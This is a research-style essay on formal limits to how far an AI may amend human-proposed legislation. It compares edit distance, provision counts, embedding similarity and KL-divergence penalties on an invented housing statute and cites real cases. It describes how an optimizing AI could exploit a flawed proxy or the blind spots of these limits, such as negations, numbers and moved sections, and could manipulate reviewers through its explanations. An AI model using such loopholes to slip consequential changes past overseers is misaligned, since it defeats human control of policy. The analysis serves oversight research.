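# Limits on how far an AI may change a human-proposed policy: edit distance, divergence and predicted consequences

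## An AI that may amend human proposals, and why its changes would be limited

AI already helps write law. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, report trials in the US House, the US Senate and other legislatures, and point out that this took no change in procedure because one legislator or assistant with a language model is enough. An AI system that did this work very well could gain great influence over what governments decide. One way to limit that influence is to have people propose policies and let the AI only choose among them. A looser version also lets the AI amend the policy it has chosen, in which case somebody has to decide how far the amendments may go.

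A rule about "how far" needs a measure of distance between the proposal, meaning the text that people wrote, and the amended policy that the AI makes from it. The measure could count changed words, or estimate how unlikely a person would be to write the result, or compare the predicted effects. These measures can give very different answers for the same edit. A short invented statute shows this:

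1. A household earning under $40,000 a year receives $200 a month.
2. This Act does not apply to a household that owns a dwelling.
3. A 1% levy on hotel stays funds the payments.
4. The housing office may set the form of application.
5. This Act ends on 31 December 2030.

Edits A, B and C each change a single word in a single section. Edit A replaces one digit, changing 2030 to 2930, which extends the payments by 900 years. Edit B deletes "not" from section 2, which brings in the homeowners the original policy excluded. Edit C changes "form" to "terms" in section 4, so an office that could design a questionnaire may now, on a natural reading, set the conditions on which a household can apply.

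### Small errors and strong search

In practice, the AI will rank policies by a proxy objective, a measurable goal that may differ from what people value. Suppose that for the housing Act it is the number of years of support per eligible household. This is a sensible goal, but it leaves out the hotels and the drafters' wish to review the scheme after a few years. When the AI only chooses among ten human proposals, these omissions do little harm, because people who cared about such things wrote all ten.

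That changes when the AI may amend proposals. If payments begin in January 2027, the Act as written gives a household at most four years of support. After edit A, the maximum is 904 years, which makes the score 226 times as high and far above that of anything a human would have drafted. The objective was flawed from the start, but the flaw did almost no harm until a search reached the texts where it mattered.

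*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone selects for it. It distinguishes four forms of the law, which tend to appear one after another as optimization grows stronger. The adversarial form, in which some agent works against the measure, is the hardest to observe while optimization is weak. Good behavior from a weak amending system is therefore poor evidence about a capable optimizer, a system that is good at finding the permitted policy that scores highest on its objective. Such a system can arrive at edit A without hostile intent if its objective omits something people value, and there is a formal result about objectives of this kind.

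### From choosing to writing

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) is the closest precedent for an AI that may only choose among options. An Oracle is an AI confined to answering questions. In the "low-bandwidth" design, it may answer only from a list that people have checked beforehand. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, this prevents escape even if the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and is trying to escape, because the answer that would free it is not on the list. If people cannot check every answer, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. In one example, they suppose that the safe length is 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers.

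Armstrong and O'Rourke are concerned with AI escape, but their counting also applies to legislation. A choice among ten proposals conveys about 3.3 bits. The invented statute has 48 words, so if the AI may replace one word in any of ten proposals of that length, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 4.8 million permitted texts, or 22 bits. With two replacements there are more than a trillion, or 40 bits. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, but that would be reassuring only if the AI picked at random. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that answers which are safe one at a time may be dangerous in combination, and an AI that picks a proposal and then amends it gives at least two answers.

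A computer program can generate amendments in bulk without any intelligence. In 2015 Roberto Calderoli, a vice-president of the Italian Senate, submitted 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform. According to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015), a program had produced them by changing a full stop or a letter in the same sentence. Calderoli wanted to obstruct the bill through the number of amendments and did not care what any one version would do, whereas a capable optimizer would rank all of them by effect.

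People already look for small edits with large effects. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) use the political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. McKay had studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009. Sanders and Schneier expect lobbyists to use AI to find more microlegislation, which legislators would struggle to detect, according to a summary in The Washington Times (2023). An AI with the power to amend proposals could do the same search itself.

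The governor of Illinois, who once could only accept or reject a bill, may now return it with specific recommendations for change, which become law if majorities in both chambers accept them. When Governor Rod Blagojevich planned to use this "amendatory veto" on some 50 bills, NPR Illinois noted that the question of how far a governor may rewrite legislation was already decades old. The state's supreme court has suggested that a governor may not substitute an entire new bill or change a bill's "fundamental purpose". These limits are stated in words rather than numbers, and they apply in addition to the legislature's vote. An AI whose amendments took effect without a vote would have more freedom than the governor does.

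### What a ban on amendment would cost

The simplest limit is to forbid the AI to amend proposals at all. Friedrich (1977), in an article on the Illinois veto, notes that a governor who cannot amend bills has to veto some of them merely because of a technical flaw in their wording. An AI that could only choose among proposals would face the same problem. If a good proposal contained a misprint, the AI would have to adopt it uncorrected or choose a worse one.

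Arkansas had a misprint of this sort in 2007. Legislators meant to make 18 the minimum age for marriage, with an exception for pregnant minors whose parents consented. A stray "not" before "pregnant" let anyone who was not pregnant marry at any age with parental consent. A commission that corrects typographical and technical errors in statutes removed the word, and a group of legislators objected that it had exceeded its powers, CBS News reported. Governor Mike Beebe thought the "not" was clearly a typographical error, but he did not want the commission "substantively acting as the Legislature", according to Fox News' *Mother Files Lawsuit Over Arkansas Marriage Law to Get Daughter Wed*. A state judge then ruled, according to Fox News' *Arkansas fixes law that allowed anyone — newborns included — to marry*, that the commission had made a substantive change and exceeded its authority, so the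 legislators had to correct the law themselves.

The commission's correction and edit B both delete one "not", but the correction restored the intended meaning in Arkansas, while edit B reverses the intended meaning of the housing Act.

### Anchor, radius, limit and penalty

A formal limit measures distance from an anchor *a*, which is a text or distribution. Here the natural anchor is the proposal that the AI has picked. The radius is the largest distance *d(x, a)* that the limit allows between an amended text *x* and the anchor. *U(x)* is the score of *x* on the proxy objective.

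Under a hard limit, the AI looks for the text *x* with the highest *U(x)* among those with *d(x, a)* ≤ *r*, where *r* is the radius. Under a penalty, it may choose any text, but it looks for the highest *U(x)* − *λd(x, a)*, where *λ* is the penalty per unit of distance.

A penalty on edit distance and a hard limit on it fail in different ways. If we measure distance in characters and score the housing Act in years of support, as before, edit A gains 900 points with a one-character change. A penalty deters it only if it exceeds 900 points per character. A penalty that large would also make the AI leave ordinary misprints alone, since hardly any correction gains that much. A hard limit has the advantage of blocking edits beyond it however much they gain. But it doesn't penalize edits within it, and a limit that lets the AI remove a stray "not" (four characters with the space) also allows edit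 A.

### When an amended policy is a new policy

The limits are meant to prevent the AI from turning a proposal into a substantively new policy, one whose effects differ in ways the people who proposed it did not choose and that they would call a different policy. At least three tests could identify such a policy. Under a disavowal test, the amended policy is new if the proposers disown it once they understand it. Under a settled-point test, it is new if its legal effect differs on a point they had settled. Under a range test, it is new if its outcomes fall outside the range spanned by all the human proposals under consideration.

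| | Disavowal test | Settled-point test | Range test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | New | New: they had settled the end date | New, unless a rival proposal was permanent |
| Edit B | New | New: they had excluded owners | New, unless a rival proposal paid owners |
| Edit C | Depends on what they expect the office to do | New, if "form" was meant to keep eligibility out of the office's hands | Not new until the office uses the power |

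The verdicts are judgements about an invented case, and the exceptions in the last column show the main weakness of the range test. Suppose a rival bill would have paid homeowners, and the housing Act's drafters wrote section 2 to exclude them. Edit B then passes because some human proposed its outcome, even though the drafters had argued against that outcome. A policy that everyone likes can also fail the range test. If the AI found a fairer levy that nobody had thought of, and the drafters gladly adopted it, the outcome would still lie outside the range.

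The other two tests give different results in the Arkansas case. The legislators had never wanted the "not", so removing it passes the disavowal test, but the judge found that this substantively changed the law they had enacted. The reverse can happen where authors leave a gap. The housing Act doesn't specify whether the $200 comes as money or vouchers. An AI that wrote in vouchers would contradict nothing the authors had settled, but they might still refuse to recognize the result as theirs.

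The disavowal test is the closest of the three to the definition. It is also the easiest to corrupt, because it depends on what the authors understand and on who explains the amendment to them. If the AI explains it, the manipulation that worried Armstrong and O'Rourke becomes possible again. Edit C is hard to judge under every test because its effect depends on decisions the housing office has not yet made.

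### Existing work near the question

One web search and three preprint searches found no proposal for a formal limit on how far an AI may amend a policy that people have written, though one may exist. Work done for other purposes contains parts of such a limit.

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a tool with which groups write policies by discussing concrete cases. Its designers instruct the AI assistant to revise a policy "slightly" and "without significant changes", so that it allows or forbids a chosen case. They set no numerical limit, and the instruction may conflict with itself, since reversing the verdict on a case may be a significant change. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a study of detecting AI-polished writing, the researchers do set a numerical limit. They tell a model how many words of a human text to edit, forbid it to edit more, and require it to preserve the meaning.

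It is doubtful that language models keep to such instructions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using an expert's feedback. Even when asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections alone, the models changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did. They also moved the essays in a common direction, into a region of the researchers' map of meaning where no human essay lay. One grammar edit changed a student's claim that the technology's perks do not outweigh its cons into a claim that its drawbacks do not outweigh its benefits. These were small models working on essays, and stronger ones may obey better. But nobody had asked for a shift towards enthusiasm about self-driving cars, and a proxy objective with a small error would contain a slight lean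 of that kind.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, describe a system in which an AI "Policy Writer" drafts the policy itself and redrafts it after each round of discussion among agents that represent people. For policies that divide a budget, they measure each participant's influence with an exact distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two allocations. Moving ten points from one priority to another gives a distance of ten. This distance would work equally well as a limit on how far an AI may change a human proposal, but only for policies that consist of shares.

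*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) restricts a governing AI by the predicted outcomes of its actions. A model of society estimates where each available action would lead, and the AI may take only those actions after which a satisfactory future remains reachable with high probability. This limit doesn't depend on any human proposal, so the AI may take an action that nobody suggested if it meets the same condition. As the model becomes less accurate, fewer actions can be verified as safe, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that the AI would eventually refuse to act.

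An AI's changes to a proposal could be limited in four ways. The simplest is to cap how many characters, words or provisions the AI may change. The second is to keep its text close to what people would plausibly have written, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of such texts. The third is to leave the wording free but cap how far the predicted effects of the amended policy may move. The fourth is to use no formula and let people judge whether the substance has changed, as the court did in Arkansas.

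## Limiting the text: edit distance, provision counts and embedding distance

Anyone who has both the proposal and the amended policy can check a limit on changes to the text, without forecasting what the policy will do or trusting the AI's account of it. The government, the opposition and a court would all get the same count of changes. The language models that revised student essays often failed to edit lightly when told to, but a program can count the changes afterwards and reject any text with too many.

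A small limit also keeps the changes short enough to read. If the AI may change only ten words of a 5,000-word statute, a legislator can look at every change within minutes. If the limit applied only to predicted effects, the AI could reword the whole statute, and somebody would have to read all of it again.

### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters or words needed to turn one text into another. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, counts each operation as one edit.

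A computer finds the distance by solving smaller versions of the same problem. Let *D(i, j)* be the distance between the first *i* units of the original and the first *j* units of the amended text. Turning *i* units into nothing takes *i* deletions, so *D(i, 0)* = *i*, and likewise *D(0, j)* = *j*. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

- *D(i − 1, j)* + 1, which deletes a unit of the original;
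- *D(i, j − 1)* + 1, which inserts a unit of the amended text;
- *D(i − 1, j − 1)* + *c*, where *c* is 0 if the two units match and 1 if one has to replace the other.

Edit C in the housing Act replaces "form" with "terms". The following grid shows the calculation of the edit distance in characters, and the distance is the number in the bottom right corner.

| | – | t | e | r | m | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
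| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| f | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| r | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| m | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The three edits are replacing "f" with "t", replacing "o" with "e" and adding "s". The same method gives these distances for all three amendments:

| | Effect | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | Extends the payments by 900 years | 1 | 1 |
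| Edit B | Brings in the homeowners | 1 | 4 |
| Edit C | May let the housing office set conditions | 1 | 3 |

Counted in words, each of the three amendments is one edit away from the proposal, so the smallest limit that lets the AI change anything permits any of them. Counting characters separates the three, but in an order unrelated to their effects, and the 900-year extension counts as the smallest change.

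### Moved passages

Levenshtein distance can also exaggerate a change. Swapping sections 3 and 4 of the housing Act has no legal effect, but it takes 18 word edits in a 48-word statute, because the method can only delete a section in one place and reinsert it in another. Hermansson and Cross (2016) introduced the DocuToads algorithm in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* to deal with this problem and help political scientists compare successive drafts of a law.

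DocuToads places the two texts along the sides of a grid, with a row or column for each word. Where two words match, the cell's value is one more than that of the cell above and to its left, so a run of shared words appears as a diagonal of rising numbers. A moved passage keeps its diagonal, but the diagonal is shifted to one side. The program traces a path back through the grid that needs as few edits as possible, and a jump to a shifted diagonal counts as a single cut-and-paste operation. Hermansson and Cross count a run as a move only if it is at least five words long, because common words such as "the" would otherwise produce false matches.

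For the 1998 act that set up the EU's Socrates education programme, the Levenshtein distance between the Council's version and the Parliament's was 1,768 edits, while the DocuToads distance was 396. Much of the gap came from passages that had moved, such as a list of possible actions that went from Article 2 to Article 3.

Hermansson and Cross regard such moves as mostly cosmetic, which is reasonable when human drafters are tidying a text, but an AI could use them to change the law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark that draws its questions from Thai court decisions, includes a section of the 1941 Bankruptcy Act that protected good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections". If an AI moved another section to just before this one, DocuToads would count one operation, but the protection would apply to a different pair of sections even though its wording had not changed.

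### Whether word counts track substance

Hermansson and Cross tested both algorithms on 20 EU acts that had gone to a Conciliation Committee, where the Council and the Parliament settle their remaining differences. Each act had three versions, which gave 60 pairs of documents. The political scientists Franchino and Mariotto had already identified 525 substantive amendments in these texts by hand. Hermansson and Cross checked whether edit distance agreed with that count.

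It agreed well. R-squared is the share of the variation in one measure explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. Across whole documents, R-squared was 0.84 for DocuToads and 0.73 for Levenshtein distance. Across 2,328 individual articles, the figures were 0.76 and 0.70.

Hermansson and Cross conclude that in texts where "every word matters", the number of edited words is a credible indicator of how much substance has changed. They explain that legislative drafting follows strict conventions, so there are few ways to express the same rule, and a change of wording usually means a change of content. Amendments are also hard to get through a legislature, so people seldom spend the effort on trivial ones.

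Hermansson and Cross warn that negations and altered numbers "can cause large semantic changes with small alterations to the text", and edit distance then underestimates the amendment. In the housing Act, edit A changes a number and edit B is a negation. Of the 100 articles on which DocuToads and the human coders disagreed most, 31 involved small changes of wording that the humans had counted as amendments. Removing all 31 reduced the unexplained variance by only 1%. DocuToads can therefore have a high R-squared and still measure short amendments poorly, and an AI under a tight limit can make only short amendments.

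The EU result is also hard to apply to an AI because the AI would choose its amendments differently. Members of the Conciliation Committees wrote amendments of whatever length their purpose required, so bigger changes tended to be longer. An AI with a ten-word limit and a proxy objective would instead look for short amendments with the largest effects. It also wouldn't face the political repercussions that, according to Hermansson and Cross, keep trivial or opportunistic changes out of a law.

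The hand-coded figures don't measure effects either, because Franchino and Mariotto counted each amendment once, whatever its importance. The test shows that longer edits tend to contain more amendments, but it gives no upper bound on the effect of a single amendment.

### Counting provisions

Another option is to limit how many articles or sections the AI may change. Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, used such a count to study whether coalition parties use parliament to correct bills drafted by another party's minister. For 336 government bills in Germany and the Netherlands, they counted the articles that parliament altered, deleted or inserted, leaving out corrections of spelling, capitalization and punctuation.

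Martin and Vanberg would have preferred to measure how each change affected policy, but they did not trust their own judgement. Modern legislation is technical, and assessing hundreds of bills would take expertise in every field the bills touched. Counting articles requires no such expertise, and other researchers can repeat the count. They also argue that the count captures some of the substance, because each article normally deals with a different aspect of a bill. They call articles the "policy subunits" of a bill and point out that parliaments usually vote on them one by one.

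Martin and Vanberg's results give this some support. About 30% of the bills passed through parliament unchanged, half had more than two changes, and one had 52. Bills on issues that divided the coalition changed more, and a rise of one standard deviation in the measure of division was associated with about 30% more article changes. This is what one would expect if the count reflects real disagreements over policy.

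A limit on the number of provisions an AI may change is easy to explain, and it confines the changes to a few places that people can then read closely. The exemption for spelling would let the AI correct misprints without using up its allowance, although the dispute over the stray "not" in Arkansas shows that people can disagree about what counts as a misprint. Choosing the number is harder. The bills in the study had about eight articles on average and underwent about four changes, so a limit that matched ordinary parliamentary practice would let the AI change a large part of a typical bill.

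The count also ignores how much changes inside an article. Hermansson and Cross obtained the texts of 66 of the German bills and compared Martin and Vanberg's hand-coded figures with their own. When they counted the articles with more than 25 edits, R-squared was 0.87, but some of this agreement comes from tuning, because they chose the cutoff that gave the best fit. When they used the total number of edited words, R-squared fell to 0.26. Some articles had several thousand words amended, and each of these articles counted as one change.

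A limit of one changed section therefore lets the AI rewrite that section completely. In the housing Act, it could replace section 4 with "Despite sections 1 and 2, the housing office decides who receives payments and how much they receive." The other four sections would keep their exact wording, but sections 1 and 2 would no longer have any effect.

The 25-edit cutoff makes sense for researchers who want to ignore trivial changes, but it creates a different loophole. No section of the housing Act has more than 12 words, so an AI could replace every word of the statute without any section exceeding the cutoff, and the provision count would be zero.

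Combining the two limits closes both loopholes. A rule might let the AI change at most ten words, in at most two sections, and count every change, however small. The AI could then no longer rewrite section 4 as above, but edits A, B and C would each still pass.

A limit could also give more weight to dangerous words. Hermansson and Cross mention that researchers can use a dictionary to weight the changes their program finds. A limit could count a changed "not", "may", "must" or numeral as 50 edits and an ordinary word as one. This would catch edits A and B and be as easy to check as a plain count. But it would miss edit C, which replaces one ordinary noun with another, and it would count the correction of the Arkansas misprint as heavily as edit B. People would also have to list the dangerous words in advance, while the AI could search for consequential words they had left out.

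### How many texts a small limit allows

A ten-word edit limit still allows a very large number of texts. In a statute of 5,000 words, with a vocabulary of 20,000, the AI can change any word into any of 19,999 others, which gives about 100 million texts with only one substitution. Roberto Calderoli's program wrote almost that many amendments to the Italian constitutional reform.

For exactly *k* substitutions, the number of texts is the number of ways to choose *k* positions, multiplied by 19,999 for each position:

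*N(k)* = C(5,000, *k*) × 19,999^*k*

Here C(5,000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions from 5,000. The last column of the table gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible texts, which is the amount of information in a choice among them.

| Words replaced | Share of the statute | Permitted texts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 10^8 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 5 × 10^15 | 52 |
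| 5 | 0.1% | 8 × 10^37 | 126 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 3 × 10^73 | 244 |
| 25 | 0.5% | 6 × 10^174 | 581 |

These figures leave out insertions and deletions, so the true numbers are higher. The last row shows 25 edits, the most an article could undergo without Hermansson and Cross counting it as amended. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a safe message from an Oracle was limited to 5 bits.

If each word has only three replacements that leave the sentence grammatical and legally meaningful, there are 15,000 sensible texts with one substitution and about 10^35 with ten. The figure of three is arbitrary, but a realistic figure would have to be much lower to make the number of sensible texts manageable.

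No computer could score 10^35 texts one at a time, but a capable optimizer could instead score the 15,000 sensible single edits, keep the best and repeat the process from there. Ten rounds would take about 150,000 evaluations. This method can miss edits that work only in combination, such as a new definition in one section and a new use of the defined term in another, but better search methods would find some of them.

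Edits A and B show that even a limit of one word allows substantively new policies. The large number of possible texts doesn't prove this, but it does show that the AI has an enormous selection of edits within the limit. This weakens the argument that a short list of changes is easy to review. A legislator who sees edit A in a marked-up copy will probably notice the year 2930 and object. But if people reject the obvious cases, the highest-scoring amendments that remain will be the ones whose effects are hard to see from the changed words. To judge edit C, for example, the legislator has to know what "terms of application" allows an office to do.

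### Rewording without changing the rule

A tight limit on text edits also forbids many harmless changes. Section 2 of the housing Act reads "This Act does not apply to a household that owns a dwelling." An AI might rewrite this as "A household that owns a dwelling falls outside this Act." The rule is the same, but the rewrite takes 10 word edits, while reversing the rule by deleting "not" takes only one. Paraphrasing a 5,000-word statute in plain language could take thousands of edits without changing any right or duty.

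No radius solves this. A limit of ten words would allow the new version of section 2, but it would also allow edits A, B and C together, with seven words to spare. A limit wide enough for a complete plain-language version would let the AI write a different statute.

Two real amendments in *NitiBench+* show that the number of provisions changed is a poor measure of an amendment's effect. Since 2025, the Thai Civil and Commercial Code has divided marital property equally between "each spouse" rather than "the man and the woman". In the benchmark's case, a court had to decide whether two plots of land were marital property to be split in half, and both texts give the same answer. The other amendment changed a section of the Bankruptcy Act that protected good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections". In 1999 the legislature replaced that phrase with "Section 115", which withdrew the protection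 from buyers whose transfers a court had revoked under section 114.

Each of these amendments takes five word edits in English translation. The benchmark classes the first as a change of wording only and the second as a change of rule. Even this classification depends on the question asked, because only the new text of the Civil Code has a rule that covers two women who divorce.

### Measuring meaning with embeddings

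Embedding distance is an attempt to measure difference in meaning instead of difference in wording. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, typically several hundred to several thousand of them, which one can treat as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Developers train the model on pairs of texts so that similar ones end up close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists *u* and *v*, it is

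cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u* · *v* multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. Two texts with the same direction score 1. The distance is 1 minus the similarity.

If such a model understood law, it would correct both faults of edit distance by placing a plain-language version of the housing Act close to the original and edit B far away. In recent tests, however, embedding models sometimes placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine models placed this sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that people had rated almost equivalent, and the ninth gave a tie. Results were better across all pairs that people had rated nearly equivalent, but the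 negation was still closer in almost a quarter of cases, against 77% for the paraphrase.

The most relevant test uses statutes. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, took sentences from two Quebec laws on car insurance and road safety and made one small edit to each, such as changing *doit* (must) to *peut* (may), removing a negation or multiplying an amount by ten. There are 373 such pairs, and on average they share 93% of their words. Baral then measured how far each edit moved a similarity score, as a fraction of the full range from an identical sentence to an unrelated one:

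margin = (*m(s, s)* − *m(s, s′)*) / (*m(s, s)* − *m(s, u)*)

Here *m* is the similarity score, *s* the original sentence, *s′* the edited one and *u* an unrelated sentence from the same laws. A measure that gave a reversed rule the same similarity score as an unrelated sentence would score 1. Seven embedding-based measures scored between 0.022 and 0.039. A simple measure of word overlap scored 0.079, so the embedding-based measures were less sensitive to a change in the law.

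So even if an AI could move a policy's embedding by only 4% of the distance to an unrelated law, it could still make the average edit in Baral's set under all seven measures. Baral's set used single sentences, and changing a word would probably move the embedding of a whole statute even less.

Numbers cause similar trouble. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on matching a question to the correct one of two answers that differed only in a number. For example, if the question is who owns over 15% of a company, an investor with a 20% stake is right and one with a 5% stake is wrong. The models averaged 54% correct, where guessing gives 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. The year in edit A has four digits, but the test excluded dates.

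In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) found a likely reason. They tested 24 models on physical quantities and concluded that similarity depends heavily on how the figures look. In the two models they examined most closely, 2.5 meters was closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. Larger and newer models were not clearly better. Reweighting the embedding dimensions to bring out any hidden information about size improved the results only slightly.

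The failure on negation is only partial, and it may be partly an effect of how people write. People tend to reverse a sentence by adding or swapping a word, but they replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested constructed pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. The two best embedding models gave the paraphrase a higher similarity than the reversal about 79 to 90% of the time. The study is small, with a single author and ten pairs in each category, but it suggests that some embeddings contain information about whether a sentence has been reversed.

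That information is hard to use in a limit with a fixed radius. Frias found that the best cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable changes moved by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity, depending on how many words the texts shared. Frias also fitted a rule that used both cosine similarity and shared words, then tested it on two other sets of examples. It scored 0.750 on one set, where chance is 0.5, but only 0.533 on the other.

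Better training might help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes fine-tuning embedding models on contrasting sentences written by a language model. According to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), training a model to notice such contrasts makes it worse at general search, but that loss may be acceptable in a model used only to measure amendments. The harder problem is that developers train on the kinds of reversal they have thought of, and the AI would be searching for others.

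Embeddings also shift when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in standard benchmarks, and the embedding models' average score fell on 18 of 20 datasets. A limit on embedding distance could therefore reject some faithful plain-language versions of a policy while accepting versions that reverse its meaning.

One measure in Baral's comparison did much better on the Quebec sentences, with a margin of 0.670. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Run in both directions, the model should give a high score only if each sentence implies the other. But it gave identical sentences an average score of only 0.78, and just 1.3% of them reached 0.99, so a strict limit would reject a statute that the AI had not changed. Baral also warns that the model may have done well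 because the edits resemble the examples such models are trained on. When Frias tried a model of this type on separately written examples, it did little better than chance.

A language model can also act as the judge. The model Baral tested had a margin of 0.370 under detailed marking instructions. In a further comparison of prompts, replacing the detailed instructions with a bare one raised the margin from 0.421 to 0.687. The model's score fell to 4.72 out of 10 when a duty became a permission, but only to 8.02 when a permission became a duty. An AI under this limit could therefore impose new obligations more easily than it could remove old ones.

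A measure can agree well with human judges on ordinary texts and still have these weaknesses. Baral also used 297 insurance clauses that a language model had simplified, and five law students had rated how well each one preserved the legal meaning. The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses correlated at 0.641 with the students' ratings, while the best embedding measure reached only 0.482. On the Quebec edits, the same difference in length had a margin of 0.011, the lowest of everything Baral tested. Length was a good guide to the quality of the simplifications because shorter clauses had usually lost something, but replacing "must" with "may" barely changes a clause's length.

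## Limiting improbability: KL divergence and quantilizers

Hardly anyone amending the housing Act would make the payments run until 2930, but edit distance doesn't measure how unlikely a change is. A limit on improbability lets the AI change any number of words, but the AI may not be much more likely to make a particular amendment than people would be.

The case for this limit is that drafters who leave the hotels out of the AI's objective would still remember them when amending the levy. Concerns that nobody has listed still shape what they write. In this sense, people have already vetted any policy they might well have written, including for problems the objective omits. Some human amendments still do harm, but governments already live with that risk. A capable optimizer adds a new risk by finding texts that score very well but that people would almost never write. If the limit lets the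 AI make such texts only slightly more common, most of the added risk disappears.

*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple without inspecting any. Suppose there are 1,000 apples and the person picks at random from the shiniest 100. Even if the rotten apple is the shiniest, the chance of picking it is only 1%.

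### A distribution over amendments

The anchor is now a probability distribution, called the base distribution. Let *Q(x | a)* be the probability that a person asked to amend proposal *a* would return the text *x*. The proposal *a* itself has some probability, because people sometimes return a proposal unchanged.

The distribution has to be conditional on the human proposal, because any long text has a tiny unconditional probability. Suppose a model of human writing gives each word an average probability of one in ten, given the words before it. The 48 words of the housing Act then have a probability of 10^−48, and a 5,000-word statute has a probability of 10^−5,000. A limit loose enough to let the AI adopt even the unchanged proposal would also let it adopt any other statute of similar length in ordinary legal prose, whatever its subject. Conditioning solves this problem because a person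 who amends the Act copies most of it. The copied words are close to certain, so nearly all the improbability comes from the changes.

### KL divergence and the Rényi family

Let *P* be the AI's own distribution over amended texts, and write *Q(x)* for *Q(x | a)*. The Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is

*D(P‖Q)* = Σ *P(x)* ln [*P(x)* / *Q(x)*]

The logarithm compares how likely the AI and people are to write a given text, and the sum averages this comparison over the texts the AI might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the AI drafts exactly as people do, and infinite if the AI has any chance of writing a text that has zero probability under *Q*.

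KL divergence belongs to a family of measures named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the member of order *α* as

*D_α(P‖Q)* = 1/(*α* − 1) × ln Σ *P(x)*^*α* *Q(x)*^(1−*α*)

As *α* approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As *α* goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio *P(x)*/*Q(x)* over all texts *x*. Capping the infinite-order divergence at *r* sets a maximum-ratio limit, which means the AI may make no text more than e^*r* times as likely as people do. The divergence never falls as *α* rises, so a maximum-ratio limit of *r* also keeps the KL divergence at or below *r*, but a KL limit does not cap the largest ratio.

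If the AI chooses only from some set of texts and keeps the human proportions within that set, the divergence of every order is minus the logarithm of the set's base probability. The set may contain a single text, so always choosing one amendment *x* gives a divergence of −ln *Q(x)*, which is 6.9 nats for a one-in-1,000 amendment. The following table applies this to the three edits, with invented base probabilities.

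| | Assumed base probability | Cost of always choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit B (brings in the homeowners) | 1 in 50 | 3.9 nats |
| Edit C (may let the office set conditions) | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| Edit A (adds 900 years) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats |

Edit A had the lowest character count of the three but now gets the highest penalty. Edit B gets a low penalty because many people would like homeowners to receive the payments, even though the original drafters decided otherwise.

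KL divergence also depends on wording. Suppose one person in ten would add a rule that admits owners of derelict houses, and there are 1,000 equally common ways to phrase it. If an AI always adds the rule, the divergence is 9.2 nats when it uses one fixed wording but only 2.3 nats when it picks among the 1,000 at random. An AI under a tight limit therefore has a reason to phrase its amendments the way people would.

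Van Erven and Harremoës also prove that divergence cannot increase when the same random process acts on both distributions. Courts, agencies and the economy together are such a process, turning texts into effects. If the AI's texts stay within *r* nats of human texts, their effects therefore stay within *r* nats of the effects of human texts, and no one has to forecast those effects to establish the bound. This guarantee requires that courts and agencies treat a text the same way whoever wrote it.

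### The best choice under a KL penalty

Suppose the AI loses *β* points of score for each nat of KL divergence. It then looks for the distribution *P* with the highest value of

E_*P*[*U*] − *β* *D(P‖Q)*

where E_*P*[*U*] is its expected score. To find the best *P*, define a reweighted version of the base distribution:

*P\*(x)* = *Q(x)* e^(*U(x)*/*β*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *U(x)* = *β* ln [*P\*(x)*/*Q(x)*] + *β* ln *Z*. If we put this into the objective, the terms in *Q* cancel and leave

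*β* ln *Z* − *β* *D(P‖P\*)*

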